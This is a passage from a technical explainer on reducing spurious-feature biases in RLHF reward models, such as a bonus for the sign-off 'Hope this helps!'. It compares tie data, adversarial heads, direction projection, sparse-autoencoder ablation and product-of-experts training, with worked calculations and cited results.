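When the developer added many ties, retraining from the start worked much better than continuing to train the biased model. On the hotel task, the average squared gap on held-out ties was 27.4 before any ties were added. Retraining with all 2,000 ties reduced it to 0.5, whereas continued training left it at 32.8, even though accuracy under the reversed correlation improved. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced biases by fine-tuning existing reward models, so retraining may not always be necessary. A developer who skips it should still measure the gap directly.

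Selection can't help if the pool doesn't contain the phrase. The hotel pool borrowed details from random training examples, and a pool of 2,000 ties that borrowed closing lines in the same way would include about one that differs in "Hope this helps!". Probing the reward model with closing lines from the training data would show which lines need ties. Making 400 ties for each of 10,000 lines would take 4 million pairs, but if only 50 lines received a substantial bonus, 20,000 pairs would be enough.

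### Features that nobody varied

Training a reward model on ties for "Hope this helps!" may leave its bonus for "Let me know if you have any questions!" unchanged. How far the correction generalizes depends on how much the network's representations of the two phrases overlap.

Older work on text classifiers gives some reason for caution. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding examples people had edited to change the correct label helped no more than adding the same amount of ordinary new data, and could make a model less robust on specially designed test examples. Bharadwaj and colleagues cite *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) for the point that generic counterfactuals sometimes fail because they aren't diverse enough.

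More varied edits can help. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), a language model made freer edits than the usual small changes to a few words. For sentiment classification, training on these edits worked better than other automatic methods, and better than training on human-written edits on most tests with text from other sources. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead target specific biases, a more modest goal than general robustness. For a sign-off, the developer can combine these approaches by making ties with "Hope that helps!", "I hope this helps" and other close variants.

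### Traces of the rewriting

A language model that adds a feature to a response may also leave other traces of its style. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' training pairs, GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected response, so a reward model could reduce its loss by penalizing GPT-4o's style as well as the feature. Their tests partly address this concern because both responses in each test pair had been rewritten, so a general penalty on rewritten text would mostly cancel out. But GPT-4o also generated the test responses, so the models may have learned something specific to GPT-4o's way of writing jargon.

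Balanced ties reduce the risk that the reward model learns to prefer or penalize traces of rewriting, because the rewritten version wins as often as it loses. Rewriting can still change a response's substance, which is Srivastava and colleagues' main objection to using paraphrases as ties. Adding a fixed phrase avoids both problems because it requires no rewriting.

Ties may also work less well if the reward model takes both responses as input at once, as in Liu and colleagues' RRM experiments. Such a model could learn to predict a tie whenever two texts are nearly identical, while still favoring the phrase in ordinary comparisons. A Bradley-Terry reward model scores each response separately, so it can't use this shortcut.

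### Features that belong in some answers

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes irrelevant features from necessary ones. The director's name in a film review is irrelevant because replacing it doesn't change whether the review is positive. The word "not" is necessary because the sentence can't be understood without it, though it can mislead a model that relies on it alone. Joshi and colleagues found that removing a necessary feature from a model's internal representation significantly hurt performance, and that balancing the data did not make performance the same with and without the feature.

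Ties train the reward model to ignore a feature on every topic where the developer uses them. Suggesting a mental health professional may be kind when a user is distressed, but it is out of place in an answer about Python. Ties drawn from every topic would teach the reward model to give the suggestion no value, even when the user is distressed. The developer could use ties only for topics where the suggestion clearly doesn't help and keep ordinary comparisons for the rest.

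When a feature's value is uncertain, judges can compare versions with and without it, and the developer can train on their choices instead of assuming a tie. Adding 400 such judgments to the original 40 pairs would reduce the standard error of the phrase's weight from 0.37 to about 0.10 if the judges split roughly evenly. These judgments would correct a win share that came from luck or from the phrase appearing in better answers. But if the original judges liked the phrase itself, asking them again would give it the same advantage, and the developer would have to decide whether to respect that preference.

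## Adversarial heads and the removal of internal directions

Training on ties teaches a reward model by example to ignore "Hope this helps!" A developer can also target the model's internal state, the list of numbers from which it computes the score. If that state is the same with and without the phrase, the score can't depend on the phrase. An adversarial head pushes the model toward this during training. After training, other methods can find the part of the internal state that encodes the feature and suppress it.

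### The encoder, the head and gradient reversal

A reward model consists of an encoder, usually a pretrained language model, and a scoring layer. The encoder turns a prompt and response into a list of a few thousand numbers, h, and the scoring layer turns h into a score. An adversarial head is a small classifier that takes the same h and outputs c, an estimate of the probability that the response contains the feature. Let z be 1 if the response contains it and 0 if not. The head's loss is

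head loss = −[z·ln c + (1 − z)·ln(1 − c)]

Training adjusts the head to lower this loss and the scoring layer to lower the ranking loss, which is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. It adjusts the encoder to lower

ranking loss − λ · head loss

so the encoder keeps information that predicts the judges' choices and loses information that reveals the feature. The constant λ sets the balance between these goals.

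Gradient reversal, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in 2015 to adapt image classifiers to new kinds of images, trains the head and the encoder in one step. A layer between them leaves h unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradients by −λ in the backward pass. The head learns to detect the feature, while the reversed gradients train the encoder to make it harder to detect.

Hiding a feature is a stronger requirement than ignoring it, because a reward model could encode the fact that a response ends with a sign-off and still give that fact no weight. If responses with the sign-off also tend to be better, the encoder can't fully hide the sign-off without hiding some of the differences in quality that go with it.

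### What a fresh classifier can still find

Adversarial heads have a longer history in text classification, where researchers used them to keep a classifier from relying on an author's demographic group. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) found that a new classifier trained on the finished representations could recover the demographic information much better than chance, even though the adversarial head's accuracy had fallen to chance during training.

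*On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Belinkov et al., 2019) applied the technique to sentence pairs whose label can often be predicted from the second sentence alone. This made the representations somewhat less biased, with only small losses in accuracy.

A faint trace of the phrase in h can still support a large bonus. If adversarial training shrinks the phrase's effect on h to a tenth of its original size, a scoring weight ten times as large restores the full 1.10 points. However, the scoring layer would need about 100 times as much training to learn this bonus, because the learning speed is proportional to the square of the phrase's strength in h. Incomplete removal might therefore still reduce the bonus learned in a single pass over the data.

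### Why a rare feature starves the head

In the invented example, the phrase ends 1 response in 4,000. A head that always answers "absent" is right 99.975% of the time. The best constant estimate is c = 1/4,000, which has an average loss of

−(1/4,000)·ln(1/4,000) − (3,999/4,000)·ln(3,999/4,000) ≈ 0.0023

in nats, the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms. A perfect detector would have a loss of zero, so 0.0023 nats per response is the most the head can gain by learning the phrase. For a feature in half of all responses, the most it can gain is 0.69 nats, about 300 times as much. In the five-pair variant, it is 0.0004.

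This makes the head's loss almost useless for monitoring. The loss is 0.0023 whether the encoder has hidden the phrase perfectly or the head has never learned to detect it.

The reward model gains even less from the phrase than the head does. A bonus of 1.10 points lowers the ranking loss by an average of 0.13 on the 40 pairs that differ in the phrase, or by 0.000065 averaged over all 80,000 pairs. With λ = 1, a well-trained head could therefore still outweigh the bonus, but training the head well is difficult.

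At the start of training, the head's gradient for a feature with frequency f is proportional to f(1 − f). This factor is 1,000 times smaller for the phrase than for a feature that appears in half of all responses. With 64 pairs per batch, about 97% of batches don't contain the phrase.

Having few examples also makes the direction the head learns less accurate. Its weights first move along the difference between the average h of responses with the phrase and the average h of the rest. With only 40 responses containing the phrase, that difference also reflects whatever else they happen to share, such as their topics. If a typical response lies a distance D from the average, the mean of 40 responses is off by about D/√40, or a sixth of D. If the phrase itself also shifts h by a sixth of D, chance similarities among the 40 responses would account for about half of what the head detects, and training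 would make the encoder hide those too. Raising λ strengthens the adversarial gradient without making its direction more accurate.

A developer can restore the signal by training the head on equal numbers of responses with and without the phrase. The head can then gain 0.69 nats, but if the same 40 responses fill half of 160,000 draws, each one appears 2,000 times and the head may memorize them. The developer can avoid this by using synthetic positives, which are made by appending the phrase to thousands of ordinary responses. Training the head to tell these from the originals requires no judgments of quality.

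Both repairs require the developer to name the phrase. A developer who has already written such pairs could use them as ties, which act directly on the score and don't require training two parts of a network against each other. None of the reward-model studies described here trained an adversarial head of this kind, so there is no direct evidence that it would do better than ties.

### Penalizing the score instead of the representation

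The closest relatives of adversarial heads in reward modeling let the encoder represent the feature but keep the score from following it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, give the reward model two outputs computed from the same h, one for quality and one for length. The ranking loss uses their sum. A second loss pulls them apart:

length loss = |ρ(quality score, length)| − ρ(length score, length)

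Here ρ is the correlation across the responses in a training batch. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. The developer then discards the length output and trains the policy on the quality score.

Chen and colleagues report that this almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. At a given response length, policies trained on the quality score also did better than those trained on an ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary model was combined with a length penalty, capped rewards and more tuning.

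Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, extend the idea to several features at once. Simple rules measure length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. Their loss is

−ln σ(score gap − λ₁·K) + λ₂·(sum of squared correlations between score and features)

K measures how similar the two responses in a pair are in these features, from 0 to 1. Pairs with similar surface features therefore need a slightly larger score gap.

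The two terms would treat a rare phrase quite differently. K is the same whichever response won, so it doesn't count against the phrase. With λ₁ = 0.1, the largest value in their experiments, it could even raise the phrase's weight, w, from 1.10 to as much as 1.15. The correlation term does oppose the bonus. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the squared correlation between score and phrase is about p·w²/2, where p is the difference rate. Every part of the slope that involves w then contains p, which cancels, leaving

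q − σ(w) = λ₂·w

With q = 0.75 and λ₂ = 0.1, w falls to about 0.74. Rarity doesn't weaken this penalty, because a correlation is already scaled by how much the feature varies. But the developer has to check every response for the phrase and skip batches that don't contain it, because the correlation is undefined there. The penalty also equalizes the average scores of responses with and without the phrase, so it pushes w too low if responses with the phrase are better for other reasons.

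Ye and colleagues report that their model's scores have near-zero correlations with length, tone and sycophancy. A similar result for a rare phrase would be weak evidence that the model ignores it, because a bonus of 1.10 points for a phrase in 1 response out of 4,000 produces a correlation of only 0.017.

A correlation pooled across prompts can also mislead for common features, because a policy's responses compete with others to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues tested an earlier correction for length bias. It reduced the average absolute pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average correlation among responses to the same prompt rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

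On RewardBench, the model that Ye and colleagues trained scored 87.8%, compared with 84.7% for a standard reward model built on the same language model. It also had the best average on RM-Bench of the models they compared. Its accuracy there was 90.6% on the Easy comparisons and 46.9% on the Hard ones, where style favors the wrong answer, against 89.0% and 46.6% for an ordinary Skywork model. The gap between Easy and Hard was no smaller, so the better average is not evidence that Ye and colleagues' model relies less on style. The list of features to decorrelate from the score included helpfulness, which a reward model should presumably reward.

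### Splitting the representation in two

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) separates the spurious information before training the reward model. The method uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a text into a short list of hidden variables and reconstructs the text from them. The method divides these variables into two groups, and an extra loss term makes one group statistically independent of a known label S, such as whether the response contains a certain phrase. The reward model takes only that group as input.

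The method can provably recover all the information unrelated to S, given unlimited data and a label that changes the distribution of the spurious variables enough. S needs only two values, such as "has the phrase" and "lacks the phrase". A rare phrase meets the formal condition, but the network would have to learn what texts with the phrase look like from 40 examples. The method also treats anything that depends on S as spurious. If the phrase came mostly from a model that wrote better answers, the method would discard some of the information about quality.

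A second theorem uses disagreement among judges instead of the label. It assumes that each judge's preferences are a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables. The good variables can then be recovered if every judge cares about all of them and no spurious variable influences every judge. The second condition would fail if all the judges slightly preferred friendly closings. With only 40 relevant pairs spread over many judges, it would also be hard to tell which judges cared about the phrase.

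The experiments used only the version with a known label. In one, Ng and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 80% of the training prompts where the user had suggested the correct answer, and to the rejected response in 20% of the prompts where the user's suggestion was wrong. If the two kinds of prompt were equally common, half of all pairs differed in the phrase, and the response containing it won 80% of the time. When they varied the proportions in the test data, their model's lowest accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model on a similar base and 49% for random scores. The phrase was fixed, like the one in the invented example, but about 1,000 times as common.

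### Projecting out a direction

Fein and colleagues leave the reward model as it is and edit h just before the scoring layer. They write pairs of responses that differ in one feature, average h over each side, and take the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction, d, in the space of internal states. They then replace h with

h − α·(d·h)·d

where d·h measures how far h extends along d. With α = 1, this removes that part of h entirely. If the scoring layer is linear, the developer can get the same result by removing the same component from the layer's weights, so the correction costs nothing at run time.

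Their test of expressed uncertainty comes closest to testing a stock phrase. Five reward models scored answers stated directly and the same answers preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Before the edit, the models chose the correct answer over a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when the correct answer began with this phrase. After the edit, this drop almost disappeared.

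Fein and colleagues also tested whether one direction held the whole feature. They trained a classifier on h to tell the two forms apart, removed the direction it used, and trained another. The table gives each classifier's separability, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Reward model | Penalty for the opening, before → after | Separability, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 → −3.6 points | 0.81 → 0.53 |
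| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | 1.00 → 0.52 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | 1.00 → 0.55 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 → 0.8 | 0.87 → 0.52 |

Length was also mostly confined to one direction, except in the smallest Skywork model, where the second classifier still reached 0.77. Agreement with the user was not confined in this way. In the AllenAI model, removing the direction for agreement on multiple-choice math problems made the model accept wrong suggestions more often (88.7%, up from 75.6%). When the model had been wrong and the user suggested the correct answer, it accepted the suggestion less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

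The successful edits also had side effects. Before the edit, when Skywork-Llama-8B could identify the right answer to those math problems, it always preferred the direct form of that answer. Afterward, it did so only 59.9% of the time, although a direct answer is better when it is correct. A related test had the models score answers labeled with low, medium or high confidence, and measured how well each model's preferred label correlated with whether it could identify the right answer. Fully removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing half as much did not lower the Llama model's correlation.

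When Fein and colleagues removed all the directions together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. But accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and the edits also changed the size of the scores. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the length, position and uncertainty directions reduced the average gap between chosen and rejected responses from 10.7 points to 5.5. A policy trained with the same KL penalty would change less, roughly as if the developer had doubled the penalty's coefficient, β.

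### Switching off units and neurons

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders in *SteerRM* to break an internal state into many units that are each more specific. They had a language model write 500 answers with Markdown formatting, plus a plain copy of each with the same wording. For each unit in the first ten layers, they divided the average difference in activity between the two versions by how much that difference varied. They set the ten units with the highest ratios to zero and rebuilt the internal state from the rest. Autoencoders were already available for the underlying language model, so this required no training.

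Across six reward models, accuracy on the Hard part of RM-Bench rose by 7.3 percentage points on average, but it fell by 5.1 points on Easy and by 1.0 on Normal. Units chosen for one model also worked on others from the same family, but with worse side effects. When Sun and colleagues applied the Skywork model's units to the Tulu model, Tulu's Hard accuracy rose by 28.4 points, but its Easy accuracy fell by 37.7 and its overall average by 6.5.

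They also tried subtracting the average difference between the formatted and plain states at each layer, without an autoencoder. Average accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, close to chance. They conclude that effective debiasing requires an autoencoder, but the results from Fein and colleagues suggest that it doesn't. Subtraction removes the same vector from every response, including plain ones that have no formatting to remove, whereas projection removes only as much of the direction as each response contains.

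The results depended on the number of pairs. With 50 pairs instead of 500, only three of the ten selected units were the same, and the Skywork model's average accuracy fell by 3.9 points. With 100 pairs, average accuracy was stable, but Hard accuracy rose by only 1.4 points, compared with 9.2 with all 500.

In a smaller experiment, Sun and colleagues took 200 math and coding comparisons and had a language model add polite phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers. The Skywork model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing units for politeness raised it to 66.0%. These changes amount to nine and ten comparisons, so they are encouraging but not precise. Rebuilding the state by itself also changed the scores, by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average in the usable layers. That is about as much as a typical bonus for "Hope this helps!", though much of it might cancel between two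 versions of the same response.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) introduces CIRM, a method that intervenes on individual neurons. CIRM computes the correlation between each neuron's activity and five features, including length, bold text and exclamation marks, over 500 examples from RewardBench. It then fixes the most strongly correlated neurons at their median values, so they no longer vary with the text. It fixed 1.7% of the neurons in one reward model and less than 0.1% in another.

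The effects on benchmarks were small. Overall RewardBench accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.2 points in both models. Hard accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 45.7% to 47.6% in the first model and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% in the second. When Shinoda and colleagues used the reward models to label data for DPO, the resulting policies mostly did better in comparisons judged by GPT-4. The largest gain in length-controlled win rate was from 37.5% to 41.9%.

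CIRM would not find the neurons for a rare phrase in ordinary examples. A sample of 500 responses would probably not contain "Hope this helps!". If one response did, the neurons most correlated with the phrase would be those that happened to reach their highest activation on that response. In the smaller model, about 2,500 of the 1.2 million neurons would do so by chance. As with the adversarial head, the developer would have to write examples with the phrase.

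### Whether a rare phrase has a clean direction

None of these studies tested a feature known to be rare in the preference data. Fein and colleagues don't report how often the uncertain opening appears in the reward models' training data, and Sun and colleagues don't report how often the polite phrases appear. Ng and colleagues used a phrase that they added to a large share of the pairs, and the other studies used common features.

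A reward model inherits most of its internal representations from a pretrained language model, which was trained on many friendly sign-offs. The phrase could therefore have a clear direction to remove, even if only 40 preference pairs trained the scoring layer to reward it. One unit that Sun and colleagues found responds to a pair of asterisks in almost any context, so the early layers can at least represent a short, fixed string specifically.

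Removing a direction works less well when a feature's effect depends on the conversation. Triple spaces, for example, raised one reward model's scores on some topics and lowered them on others. The spacing must move h differently in the two cases, so removing the average of those movements could leave most of both effects in place.

To check whether a projection will work before editing anything, a developer can append the phrase to several hundred responses on many topics and measure the shift in h for each one. With a linear scoring layer, the bonus is the dot product of the scoring weights and that shift. If the shifts point the same way on every topic, a single projection will remove nearly all of the bonus. The direction may also cover variants such as "Hope that helps!", which would make it more useful than a text search. If only the exact phrase matters, deleting it from each response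 before scoring is simpler.

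## Product-of-experts training

Product-of-experts training removes the reward model's incentive to learn a feature, whereas adversarial heads and projections remove the feature from the model's internal state. During training, a second model called the bias expert raises the scores of responses that end with "Hope this helps!", so the main model can fit the judges' choices without rewarding the phrase itself. The developer then discards the bias expert and uses the main model alone.

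### Adding the two models' scores

For a preference pair, let Δ_main be the main model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, and let Δ_bias be the same gap in the expert's scores. The combined probability of the judges' choice is

σ(Δ_main + Δ_bias)

Adding the gaps multiplies the odds, hence the word "product". If the main model gives the chosen response a 60% chance (odds of 1.5) and the expert gives it 75% (odds of 3), the combined odds are 4.5, or an 82% chance.

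Training minimizes −ln σ(Δ_main + Δ_bias). The derivative with respect to the main model's gap is

−(1 − σ(Δ_main + Δ_bias))

so each pair pushes the main model's gap up with a force of 1 − σ(Δ_main + Δ_bias). The force depends on how well the expert already predicts the pair:

| Expert's probability for the actual winner | Force when Δ_main = 0 | Force when Δ_main = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
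| 50% | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.55 |

If the expert already strongly favors the preferred response in a pair, training on that pair changes the main model little. If the expert scores both responses equally, training is the same as usual. If the expert strongly favors the rejected response, the pair keeps producing large updates even after the main model ranks it correctly.

The loss depends only on the sum of the two gaps. If the expert is fixed, the main model can therefore match an ordinary reward model's loss by learning the ordinary model's scores minus the expert's. If training reaches the optimum and there is no weight decay, the method subtracts whatever the expert has learned and leaves everything else unchanged.

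### Origins in language inference

Geoffrey Hinton proposed products of experts in 2002 as a general way to combine models. In 2019, three groups used them to discourage models from relying on shortcuts in language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models can often guess the answer from a word such as "not" in the second sentence, or from the number of words the sentences share.

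Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train an expert on the suspicious features alone, then freeze it and train the main model with the two models' predictions multiplied together. They justify the product by assuming that the biased feature provides no information about the rest of the example once the correct answer is known. It follows from Bayes' rule that the probability of an answer is proportional to the product of the two predictions, divided by how common that answer is overall. The division makes no difference for preference pairs, because the two responses can be listed in either order, which makes both answers equally common.

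In one of their tests, Clark and colleagues added a token that usually ruled out one of the three possible answers. On data where the token was random, ordinary training reached 68.1% accuracy. Reweighting, which gives less weight to examples that the expert predicts well, reached 70.4%. Product-of-experts training reached 77.3%, close to the 78.9% of a model trained without the bias. The expert gave the right answer a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so reweighting treated nearly all examples alike. This particular advantage over reweighting doesn't extend to preference pairs, which have only two possible winners, so ruling one out identifies the other.

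He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, arrived at the same loss by training the main model to correct the expert's errors. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, trained both models at once but gave the expert its own loss. Their method raised accuracy from 56.5% to 66.3% on a fact-checking test designed to make claims uninformative without the evidence. More recently, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that the approach performed best on the tasks it examined.

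### An expert for a known phrase

In the invented example, the phrase won 30 of its 40 pairs. A developer can build an expert by hand that gives ln 3 points to any response ending with "Hope this helps!" and 0 to any other. If w is the main model's bonus for the phrase, its best value satisfies

σ(w + ln 3) = 0.75

which gives w = 0. The difference rate p multiplies the whole slope and drops out, as it did without an expert, so the result is the same for 40 pairs in 80,000 or 40 in 80 million.

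As with reweighting, the forces from the wins and the counterexamples already balance at the start of training, so the length of training and the strength of weight decay don't matter in this simple model. A large network can still upset the balance by memorizing the counterexamples.

Calculating the expert's bonus from the counts is safer than learning it by gradient descent, because the expert would also be slow to learn a rare phrase. With a weight decay of λ = 0.0001, the expert's bonus would settle at 0.56 instead of 1.10. A main model with the same decay would then learn a bonus of 0.27.

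Like reweighting, the method can also overcorrect. If the phrase wins only because it appears in better answers, subtracting ln 3 leaves it with a penalty of 1.10 points. Clark and colleagues saw a similar effect when they deliberately broke their independence assumption. On examples where the added token was random, the main model assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the answer the token indicated, whereas an unbiased model would have assigned 33%.

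They fixed this by letting the main model scale the expert's contribution. For preference pairs, the combined probability would become

σ(Δ_main + g·Δ_bias)

where the main model computes g, which can't be negative, from the example. Accuracy in that test rose from 71.9% to 75.8%. But a model can also set g close to zero and learn the bias itself, which happened on some of the question-answering datasets. Clark and colleagues discouraged this with an extra penalty, whose strength they chose using the test set. Forty pairs would give a developer very little data for making that choice.

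A simpler solution for a single phrase is to train an ordinary reward model, measure its bonus for the phrase on edited answers, and give the expert that bonus instead of ln 3. If other features already explain the wins, the measured bonus is near zero and the expert subtracts almost nothing.

### When the phrase never loses

In the five-pair variant, the response with the phrase won every time, so an expert trained for long enough assigns a probability close to 100% to that outcome. Suppose the expert gives the phrase 4.6 points, which corresponds to a 99% chance of winning. By the time an ordinary reward model would have learned a bonus of 0.19, the main model would have learned a bonus of only 0.004.

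The main model then learns almost nothing from those five pairs, either about the phrase or about anything else in them, so the effect is close to deleting them. He, Zha and Wang describe the extreme case, in which the bias alone is enough to predict the answer to every training example. The main model then receives no gradient, and the developer needs new or augmented data. Here, the main model can still learn everything it needs about quality from the other 79,995 pairs.

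As with deletion, though, the main model may still favor the phrase for other reasons, such as its pretraining, and the expert can't remove a preference that the expert itself lacks.

### Training both models together

If both models start from zero and train only on the combined loss, the data determines only the sum of their bonuses. A main model with a bonus of 0 and an expert with 1.10 fit the 40 pairs exactly as well as the reverse.

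The training settings determine how the bonus is split between the main model and the expert. With equal learning rates and plain gradient descent, each model gets the same gradient and ends up with a bonus of 0.55. If the expert learns three times as fast, the main model ends up with 0.27. With weight decay, the bonuses at the optimum are inversely proportional to the two penalties, so if the main model's penalty is twice the expert's, it gets a third of the total. The main model's bonus goes to zero only if the expert has no penalty, and reaching that optimum may take far longer than one pass over the data.

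Even an equal split would help, because halving the bonus keeps the phrase out of most of the policy's responses at β = 0.1.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train the expert with a separate loss, which determines how the bonus is split between the expert and the main model. This loss moves the expert's bonus toward ln 3 regardless of what the main model does, so the main model's bonus then has to return to zero. But the two bonuses grow at nearly the same rate early in training, and training may end before a rare phrase gets past that stage. Fitting the expert before the main model avoids this problem.

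### A length expert for reward models

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, appear to have been the first to apply the method to reward models. They wanted a bias expert that would learn to prefer longer responses without being given length as an input, so they limited its ability to understand the text. The expert had 560 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for the main model, and a higher learning rate. They also added random noise to its representation of each token, which obscures a text's meaning but not its length. They trained both models together on the combined loss.

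The experiments used two sets of conversations from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers, with policies trained on the main model's scores. For policies that started from Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, average response length rose by about 35% on both datasets with ordinary training and by 14% to 16% with the new reward model. Policies built on two other models changed less, with responses 1% to 5% shorter than under the ordinary reward model. Human judges gave the Alpaca policy trained with the new reward model a win rate of 57.5% against the one trained the ordinary way, counting ties as half a win.

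The correlation between score and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for one reward model but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for another. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method reduces length bias but may not eliminate it.

It is unclear how well the expert was limited to length. In one test, it predicted 66.6% of the judges' choices, almost as many as the main model (67.5%). It had probably learned more than length, because the longer response won only about 58% of the test pairs in related data from *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025). However, in a separate comparison of model sizes, a 560-million-parameter expert scored only 56.4%, which length alone could explain.

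Shen and colleagues' setup is poorly suited to a rare phrase. Noise in the token representations makes an exact phrase harder for the expert to recognize, so the main model would learn most of the bonus. Even without the noise, under the simple model, the main model would still learn 0.42 of the 1.10 points at their learning rates of 0.000008 for the expert and 0.000005 for the main model.

### Later comparisons

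*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) compares Shen and colleagues' method with a new method, DIR. DIR closely resembles the adversarial head, with a classifier that predicts whether the chosen response is the longer one.

The paper trained policies with each reward model and averaged their accuracy over nine benchmarks of general ability:

| Reward model | Llama 3.1 policy | Llama 3 policy |
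|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 62.8% | 55.7% |
| Ordinary Skywork model | 63.3% | 56.9% |
| Product of experts | 63.1% | 57.9% |
| DIR | 66.2% | 59.3% |

The product of experts thus performed about the same as the ordinary model on these benchmarks. They mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so they are a poor measure of how much length bias remained. The paper treats the method as designed for length, so it did not test the method on sycophancy.

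The same paper reports that chosen responses in the Skywork training data average 623 tokens, while rejected ones average 707. An ordinary reward model trained on this data still gave higher scores to longer responses, with a correlation of 0.53 between score and length on RM-Bench. An expert trained on those pairs might learn no preference for length, or even a preference for shorter responses, and so fail to correct the bias.

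Zhao and colleagues limit their helper model more strictly than Shen and colleagues did, by giving it only the response's length. The helper learns to predict the reward model's scores from length, and the reward model is then trained so that its scores are uncorrelated with those predictions. They found that scores rose steeply with length among short responses and leveled off among long ones. They don't test a product of experts, but the same restriction would work for one, because an expert whose only input is whether a response contains the phrase can learn about quality only through the phrase.

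### Weak models as experts for unknown biases

If the developer doesn't know which feature to give the expert, they can use a weak general-purpose model in its place. This assumes that the weak model will learn the shortcuts but not the real task. Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice rely on a similar assumption.

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, make the expert weak by training it on very little data. For language inference, they trained a copy of the main model for three epochs on 2,000 examples chosen at random from 392,000. For detecting duplicate questions, they used 500 examples. On HANS, a test in which shared words suggest the wrong answer half the time, a main model trained with this expert scored 68.5%, compared with 61.5% for ordinary training and 67.9% for training with an expert built specifically for shared words.

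A random sample of 2,000 from the 80,000 preference pairs would contain, on average, one pair that differs in "Hope this helps!", and about 36% of such samples would contain none. Of samples with 500 pairs, 78% would contain none. In the five-pair variant, even a sample of 2,000 would contain no such pair 88% of the time.

Utama and colleagues trained ten weak models as a check, and one never rose above chance. They suggested that its sample might have contained too few biased examples, and noted that a developer could easily spot this failure and draw a new sample. An expert that misses a rare phrase would be much harder to spot, because its accuracy would look normal.

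*Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) avoids the sampling problem by training the expert on all the data. The expert is weak because it has only 4 million parameters, compared with the main model's 110 million. On the HANS examples where shared words mislead, the method raised the score from 26.7% to 56.4%.

The expert seems to have learned two common shortcuts that researchers already knew about. In 43% of 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high confidence, it had predicted a contradiction and the second sentence contained a negation. In another 43%, it had predicted that one sentence followed from the other, and the two shared many words.

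Training a weak model on all 40 pairs is not enough for it to learn the phrase, because rare features need much more training than common ones. The weak model would mostly learn length, formatting and other common patterns, so subtracting its scores would leave the main model's bonus for the phrase at 1.10.

A larger or longer-trained expert would come closer to learning the phrase, but it would also learn more about quality, which the main model would then lose. Even with weak experts, accuracy on ordinary test examples fell from 84.5% to 80.7% for Utama and colleagues and to 81.4% for Sanh and colleagues.

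Both groups soften the method to recover some of that accuracy. Sanh and colleagues add the ordinary loss to the combined loss. With equal weights and an expert fixed at ln 3, this would bring the main model's bonus for the phrase back to 0.63. Utama and colleagues gradually reduce the expert's influence to 80% of its original strength, which would leave a bonus of 0.22.

Utama and colleagues' rule for choosing the expert also transfers badly to preference data. They look for a weak model that is 60% to 70% accurate, which is well above chance when there are three possible answers. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, a full 7-billion-parameter reward model scored about 67%, so an expert in that range could be nearly as accurate as the main model.

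### An expert that reads only the closing line

A developer can also limit the expert to one part of the response, without naming a phrase. He, Zha and Wang tested this by planting a cue at the start of the second sentence and giving the expert that whole sentence. When the cue matched the correct answer in 90% of training examples, accuracy when the cue was no help fell by about 20 points under ordinary training and by at most about 5 points with the expert.

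For sign-offs, the expert could be a table of closing lines that appear in at least five training pairs. Each line's bonus would be the logarithm of its wins divided by its losses, with 0.5 added to each count to keep the result finite. "Hope this helps!" would get ln(30.5/10.5) ≈ 1.07 points, leaving about 0.03 for the main model to learn. In the five-pair variant, the expert's bonus would be 2.4 points, and the main model would learn a bonus about a sixth of the usual size. Unlike a neural network, a table of counts doesn't need more training to learn its rare entries.

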